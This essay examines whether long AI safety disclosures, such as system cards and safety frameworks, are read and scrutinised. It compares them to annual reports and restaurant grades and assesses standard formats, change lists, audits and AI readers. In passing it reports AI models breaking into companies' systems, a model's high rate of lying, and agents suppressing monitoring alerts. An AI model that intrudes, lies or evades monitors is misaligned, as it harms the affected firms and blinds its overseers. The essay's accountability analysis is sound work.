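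Much of the sceptics' argument concerns ordinary people making personal decisions, so it applies less well to system cards. Everyone who wanted to protect their own data had to read privacy policies themselves or trust someone who had, whereas one person can find a fault in a system card and publish it for everybody. A researcher could read more than 50 cards as long as the one for Fable 5.1 in the 244 hours that one internet user would need to read a year's worth of privacy policies.

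Two of the sceptics' points do apply to frontier AI. Developers publish cards, addenda and risk reports faster than most people can follow, and California's legislators kept the disclosure duties in SB 53 but dropped the more expensive audits.

Privacy policies were also useful without millions of readers. A website didn't have to publish one, but if it did and the company broke it, the Federal Trade Commission could take action. SB 53 treats safety frameworks in much the same way. An unread promise can therefore still matter if someone with legal authority eventually compares it with what the company did.

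### Investors who missed a changed sentence

Annual reports, which listed American companies file with the SEC on Form 10-K, are the closest match to AI safety documents. The average 10-K between 1995 and 2014 had 44,430 words, about the same as the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Professionals with money at stake have a strong reason to read 10-Ks.

Few people seem to open companies' annual reports. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) examined the logs of the SEC's public database from 2003 to 2012 and found that investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after the company filed it. That figure understates the readership, because investors can get the same text from data services such as Bloomberg. Famous companies presumably attract more readers than the average.

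Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, asked what investors miss. They compared each company's reports with those it had filed a year earlier, using several measures of how similar the wording was. One of these, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that appear in either:

similarity = words in both texts ÷ words in either text

"We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of the six distinct words they contain between them, an overlap of 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" shares two of eight with the first sentence, an overlap of 0.25.

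Most of the changes were bad news, and share prices did not react when companies filed them. Prices moved over the following months, as the problems showed up in earnings or in the press. An investor who bought shares in companies whose filings had changed little, and bet against those whose filings had changed a lot, would have earned up to 7% a year more than standard models of risk and return predict. Cohen and colleagues found that the figure was over 22% when they looked only at the risk factors section.

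The paper's example is Baxter, a medical products maker that had trouble with its Colleague infusion pump. In one report, Baxter wrote that further charges related to the pump were possible. A year later, in February 2010, it wrote that "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" were possible. The share price did not move. In late April and early May, newspapers reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps and that Baxter was recalling its own, and the shares lost more than 20% in about two weeks.

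This counts somewhat against the second view. Thousands of experts could have made money by spotting these changes, but for months they mostly missed them. An AI watchdog doesn't profit from finding a weakened commitment, so it has less reason to look.

Length may not be the main reason investors missed changes in companies' annual reports. The reports grew about sixfold over the period, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that length and complexity made the changes easier to miss. But changes in wording still predicted stock returns after the researchers controlled for document length, and they put more emphasis on investors' failure to compare each report with the previous one. The reports print last year's figures beside this year's in the financial tables, but don't do the same for the text.

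Download records support this explanation. When more of the people who downloaded a new report had also downloaded the previous one, the stock price reacted sooner and the delayed effect was smaller. *Investor Attention, Textual Style, and Insider Trading Plans* (Baeza, 2022) found that investors looked up more of a company's past reports when the new one was hard to read.

Safety frameworks have the same weakness. Zhu compared successive versions and found that developers' own accounts did not mention 30% of the material changes at all. A missed change in a framework may also go unnoticed for longer, because there are no quarterly earnings to expose it. Readers also need the old text to find what changed. The SEC keeps past annual reports online, but Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework.

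### Three other obstacles

People often blame length when outside scrutiny of a disclosure fails because of vague wording, withheld evidence or outsiders' lack of power to act. Length was the obstacle if a shorter document or more reading time alone would have let outsiders get further.

Careful reading can't settle what vague wording means. The Midas Project and OpenAI both knew the framework's condition on safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex but disagreed about what it meant. A factory's emissions figure can be false, but it leaves little room for dispute about its meaning.

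In theory, companies may publish **withheld evidence** without being required to. Economists have argued that if customers can check claims at no cost, companies with good results will publish them, and everyone will assume the worst about those that stay silent. The companies with the next-best results then have to publish too, and the same pressure reaches each company below them. Hygiene scores rose by 3.9% where Los Angeles restaurants could choose whether to display their hygiene cards, close to the 5.3% rise where display was compulsory. But Jin and Leslie warned that the restaurants with a choice may have been preparing for a compulsory rule.

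A later scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, turned out differently. The county introduced voluntary restaurant grades in 2011, and only 58% of the inspections that followed led to a published grade. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that the best A-grade restaurants were less likely to publish their grades than weaker A-grade restaurants. They think some of the best withheld their grades to show they didn't need the endorsement. A missing result is therefore hard to interpret, even when the grade is simple and official. It is harder still for AI, where Chaudhury found that outsiders could directly verify only about a fifth of the claims developers did publish.

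A lack of power can limit what people can do about a fault they have found. A restaurant's diners can leave, its investors can sell their shares and a health inspector can close its kitchen. A watchdog that finds an AI developer has broken a safety commitment has less direct power, though it can publish an article or write to an attorney general.

### Where scrutiny stopped in the AI cases

The table applies this test to eleven cases from the past two years.

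| Case | What would have let outsiders get further | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI places o3 below its biological threshold | An explanation of what result would have crossed it | Withheld evidence |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card | The card | Withheld evidence |
| Google updates Deep Think without publishing new safety results | The results | Withheld evidence |
| Anthropic counts a missing survey answer as a "no" | The follow-up answers | Withheld evidence |
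| Anthropic's bioweapons filters don't cover contractors' chats | Earlier disclosure | Withheld evidence |
| A Gemini model breaks into three companies | Disclosure before a reporter asked | Withheld evidence |
| xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 despite its high rate of lying | Someone able to enforce xAI's limit | No power to act |
| Anthropic drops its unconditional pledge to pause | Someone able to hold it to the pledge | No power to act |
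| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | A state office able to require a report | No power to act |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards | A clearer condition in the framework | Vague wording |
| Developers' accounts leave out 118 changes to their frameworks | More time to compare the versions, or a full list of changes | Length |

Withheld evidence was the main obstacle in six of the eleven cases, a lack of power in three, vague wording in one, and length in one. Sorting the cases involves some judgment. For example, xAI said its rule did not apply to a coding model, so one could call that case a dispute over wording. The list also contains only faults that somebody eventually found, so it probably understates the importance of length. The last row counts as a single case but contains 118 separate changes. For anyone tracking what developers have promised,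 length and poor change logs may well be the biggest obstacle.

Withheld evidence still seems to be the most common obstacle to finding out what a developer actually did. No public document disclosed that Anthropic's filters were off or that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, so closer reading would not have revealed either fact. Greater expertise would not have helped either, unless the company gave the experts access. METR found the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic replied to its questions.

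Withheld evidence and a lack of power also overlap, because most people who currently read these documents cannot compel a developer to answer. The Midas Project could only ask Google what it had tested, while the EU's AI Office can now demand documents and access to the model. Legal power is not always enough, since California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with material that was already public.

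Shorter documents would therefore have made little difference in most of these cases, and might have made some worse. The Midas Project's complaint and METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey both drew on details that a developer could easily have cut from a long document to shorten it.

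## Would audits, standard formats or AI readers make the documents easier to use?

Most of the AI cases stalled because a developer had withheld a fact, and only an auditor with inside access can do much about that. Standard formats would make test results easier to interpret, and a list of changes would spare readers from comparing two versions of a framework line by line. AI systems can already do some of the reading cheaply. Most of these remedies are new or only proposed, so we have less evidence about how well they work than about the problems.

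### A standard format for test results

A standard format is a checklist of what a developer should say about each test. It reduces vague wording and makes withheld information easier to spot, because an empty field is more obvious than an omission in prose.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a format for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, who graded the answers and what score would have changed the developer's conclusion. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Developers can leave out dangerous details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them.

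OpenAI's o3 model shows how much one detail can matter. A loose report of its result on a virology test would read:

> o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor, o1.

A report closer to the standard might read:

> The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, a skill that could help someone make a biological weapon. We used an easy version, in which the model chooses one correct answer. On it, o3 and o1 both scored 59%, perhaps because this version no longer separates strong models. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Before testing, we decided that a score below [figure] would be strong evidence that a model lacks this skill.

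The wording is invented, but the scores are real. A reader of the loose report would conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1, although the harder version shows that o3 was better. OpenAI did say which version it had used. It could not have included the second pair of scores, because SecureBio, which made the test, did not publish its recommended method or run the harder version until later. OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easy version might not show progress.

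*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria assessed across the individual tests and the overall conclusions, 16 were partly met by at least one report, so the developers could improve by copying one another. No report stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions, which is why the example above has a blank. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When the paper's researchers added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the other three.

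All three reports predate STREAM, so they can't show whether developers would use it. People who helped write the standard also ran the study. STREAM grades only how well a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. That would still be progress, because outsiders could then see that the test was bad.

The bigger risk with standard forms is that developers won't fill them in. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, note that such forms duplicate work for developers and have had little uptake. They built a system that spares developers this work by filling in a standard record automatically from public sources, though it can't supply details that nobody published. They ran it on about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, mostly from ordinary performance tests rather than tests for dangerous capabilities. In 96.5% of cases, the record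 lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the settings used to generate answers.

### Formats for evaluators and internal use

*Audit Cards* proposes a similar format in which the people who run tests would report who they are, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. The paper scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 to 2 on each topic. The average was 1.15 for explaining how the test worked, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. None of the 20 reports specified what change to the model would make the results out of date.

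The team also interviewed ten experts, who said that other evaluators use these reports more than policymakers do. Policymakers are short of time and technical knowledge, and tend to read for the main points. Ten interviews are not many, but they suggest that a more complete technical form won't attract officials unless it also marks the parts that matter to them.

Developers' internal use of their own models may need a standard format most. California and the EU both ask about it, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither specifies which facts to disclose. They propose questions in four categories, including these:

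| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as cyberattacks? |
| Usage | Do models work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? |
| Safeguards | Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit, and who has access? |

The question about monitors is well chosen. It might have brought out sooner that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts.

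Charnock and colleagues would let developers publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. This protects trade secrets, but it would also allow summaries as vague as "we monitor our models." They admit that companies may still worry about how some answers would look.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, offers a single report format for California, New York and the EU. This would save developers from writing three versions and help regulators compare companies. The public would gain less, because California and New York keep these filings confidential. The paper also calls for a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, because Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing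 it.

### A duty to list every change

Readers miss small edits in revised frameworks, and this is the one obstacle that clearly comes from the documents' length. A full list of changes would deal with it. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. An entry for the Google DeepMind threshold discussed earlier might read: "The threshold for AI that speeds up research previously gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. It is now progress faster than historical rates, with no number. This change makes the commitment weaker."

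Listing the material changes in each revision would be manageable. The eight revisions for which Zhu could calculate a rate averaged 49 material changes each, and the people who made them presumably know what they are. Existing laws require less. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois, like California, requires a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer can justify a whole revision in a few paragraphs without naming the commitments that the revision weakened.

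A developer could also comply by publishing a redline, or marked-up copy. Zhu would accept one, but warns that it can leave the important edits unflagged. Anthropic's redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy did not state the direction of two of the five material changes. In a complete rewrite, a redline would probably mark most of the document, and readers would again have to compare two long texts. It would be better to require the list and use the redline to check it.

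Two gaps would remain. The developer would decide which changes are material, a term California's law uses but doesn't define, and could call a weakened promise a clarification. Developers also sometimes change a document without calling it a new version. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label. Two of the replacements made material changes. A regulator that keeps dated copies could catch both problems. The EU's AI Office already receives signatories' framework updates, so it could compile the list itself.

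### A paid reader with access to the evidence

An auditor can ask for records that a developer left out of its published documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework by reading internal reports, interviewing staff and inspecting its systems. Employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers. Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews by May 2025. A year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, leading companies' frameworks still sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

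Reviews can involve very different amounts of work. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm looks at policies and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place. In the most demanding, the firm works with subject experts and examines technical systems, and the company publishes a summary and delays some actions until it complies in key areas.

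Even a thorough compliance review won't fix a weak promise, because the reviewer only checks whether the company did what it said. Homewood and colleagues treat the adequacy of the framework as a separate question. But reviewers can turn a framework into a list of specific controls before they start, which would help with vague wording. Trying this with OpenAI's framework would probably have revealed the unclear condition that OpenAI and The Midas Project later argued about.

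*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that outsiders know how much they can learn from an audit.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
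| 2. Moderate | Months | Internal safety documents, samples of training logs, staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

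They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

An audit's level affects what it might catch. For example, a level 1 auditor testing one model would very probably have missed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapons filters on its human feedback platforms. A level 2 auditor would have found it only by including those platforms in the sample. A level 3 auditor could have looked anywhere, but would still have had to think of looking there.

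Cost should not stop the largest developers from commissioning audits. A $1 million audit is about 0.003% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. Security is a better reason for caution, since each auditor is another person who could leak or lose secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by showing the most sensitive files only on their own premises and recording who opens them.

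Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that already test AI systems or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the practical difficulties, but their organisations could also benefit if audits became standard. The proposed levels are a sensible way to describe audits, but nobody has yet shown that an audit at a given level finds the problems it should.

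### Who pays, and who sees the findings

An auditor that a developer hires and pays could lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, to avoid depending on one client, and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. At level 3 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. A state could do this by charging developers a fee and choosing the auditor itself. New York already charges large developers to fund its AI office, though not to pay for audits.

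Illinois will be the first state to require audits of large frontier developers, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law requires an annual "independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says the auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This would give at least one reader some of the evidence that developers withhold from the public.

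The developer still hires the auditor. Before the Illinois bill became law, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reported that neither side could have a financial interest in the other beyond payment for the audit, and that the payment could not depend on the result. These rules prevent an obvious bribe, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer.

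The public will see only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, which the law requires the developer to publish within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A summary could report that the developer "substantially complied" without revealing which commitment it broke. A useful summary would at least disclose which commitments the auditor checked, any the developer missed, what access the auditor had, and what fee it received. *Audit Cards* covers most of these items.

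California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report misconduct by them. It addresses the quality of auditors and would not by itself make a developer hire one.

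In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would match this. Evaluators who are there every week could notice problems that an annual visit would miss. But they could also come to see the staff as colleagues, and the companies could end the arrangements because they are voluntary. The evaluators' value to outsiders will depend on whether they can publish criticism without the company's permission. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic had a veto over METR's review.

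The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House that month also provides for an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois's promise of audits is therefore stronger, although its audits start later and may be narrower.

### Reading by AI systems

AI systems mainly solve the problem of length. A model can compare two versions of a framework in minutes, and it doesn't tire as a human reader might. Cost is hardly a barrier. Mamirov and colleagues used AI systems to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3.

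The accuracy of AI readers is harder to establish, but Zhu's study has some of the few measurements on safety frameworks. Claude sorted 710 entries by what had happened to each commitment and whether the developer had announced the change. After an initial review, Zhu compared the results with several fresh readings by Claude and re-examined the disagreements. Zhu then changed 43 of the 710 decisions (6%) about what had happened to a commitment and 125 (18%) about whether the developer had announced the change. Claude was therefore better at finding a change than at judging whether the developer had disclosed it properly.

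Zhu was the only human judge, so these are not true error rates. Three repeat runs by Claude agreed closely on which changes were material (0.92 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but copies of the same model can share a mistake. Zhu also confirmed that each passage Claude quoted appeared in the original documents. This is an easy way to catch invented quotations, though a model can quote a sentence correctly and still misinterpret it.

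An AI reader may also have a conflict of interest. In Zhu's study, Claude assessed framework revisions by seven developers, including its maker, Anthropic. Anthropic could have influenced how the model judges the company, deliberately or not. The results don't appear to especially favor Anthropic, whose 2026 rewrite was close to the average. But every AI coder was a Claude model, so the checks could not reveal a bias that all the models shared.

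Researchers could test for favouritism by replacing the company's name and seeing whether the model's assessment changes. This won't work if the model recognises the document anyway. They could also give the same text to models from several rival developers and have a person settle the disagreements. Planting known weaknesses in a document and counting how many each model finds would measure accuracy more directly.

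Illinois may make automated checks easier. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the summaries in transparency reports must be machine-readable. But automated checks can't evaluate test results that developers leave out, and developers that expect AI readers may start tailoring their documents to get favorable AI assessments.

AI could help an auditor inside the company assess withheld evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting AI systems summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. The developer would probably prefer to use its own model, so that the files never leave its computers. The auditor would then rely on the audited company's product to describe evidence the auditor can't see. A safer arrangement would let the auditor choose the model and check a random sample of its summaries against the original files.
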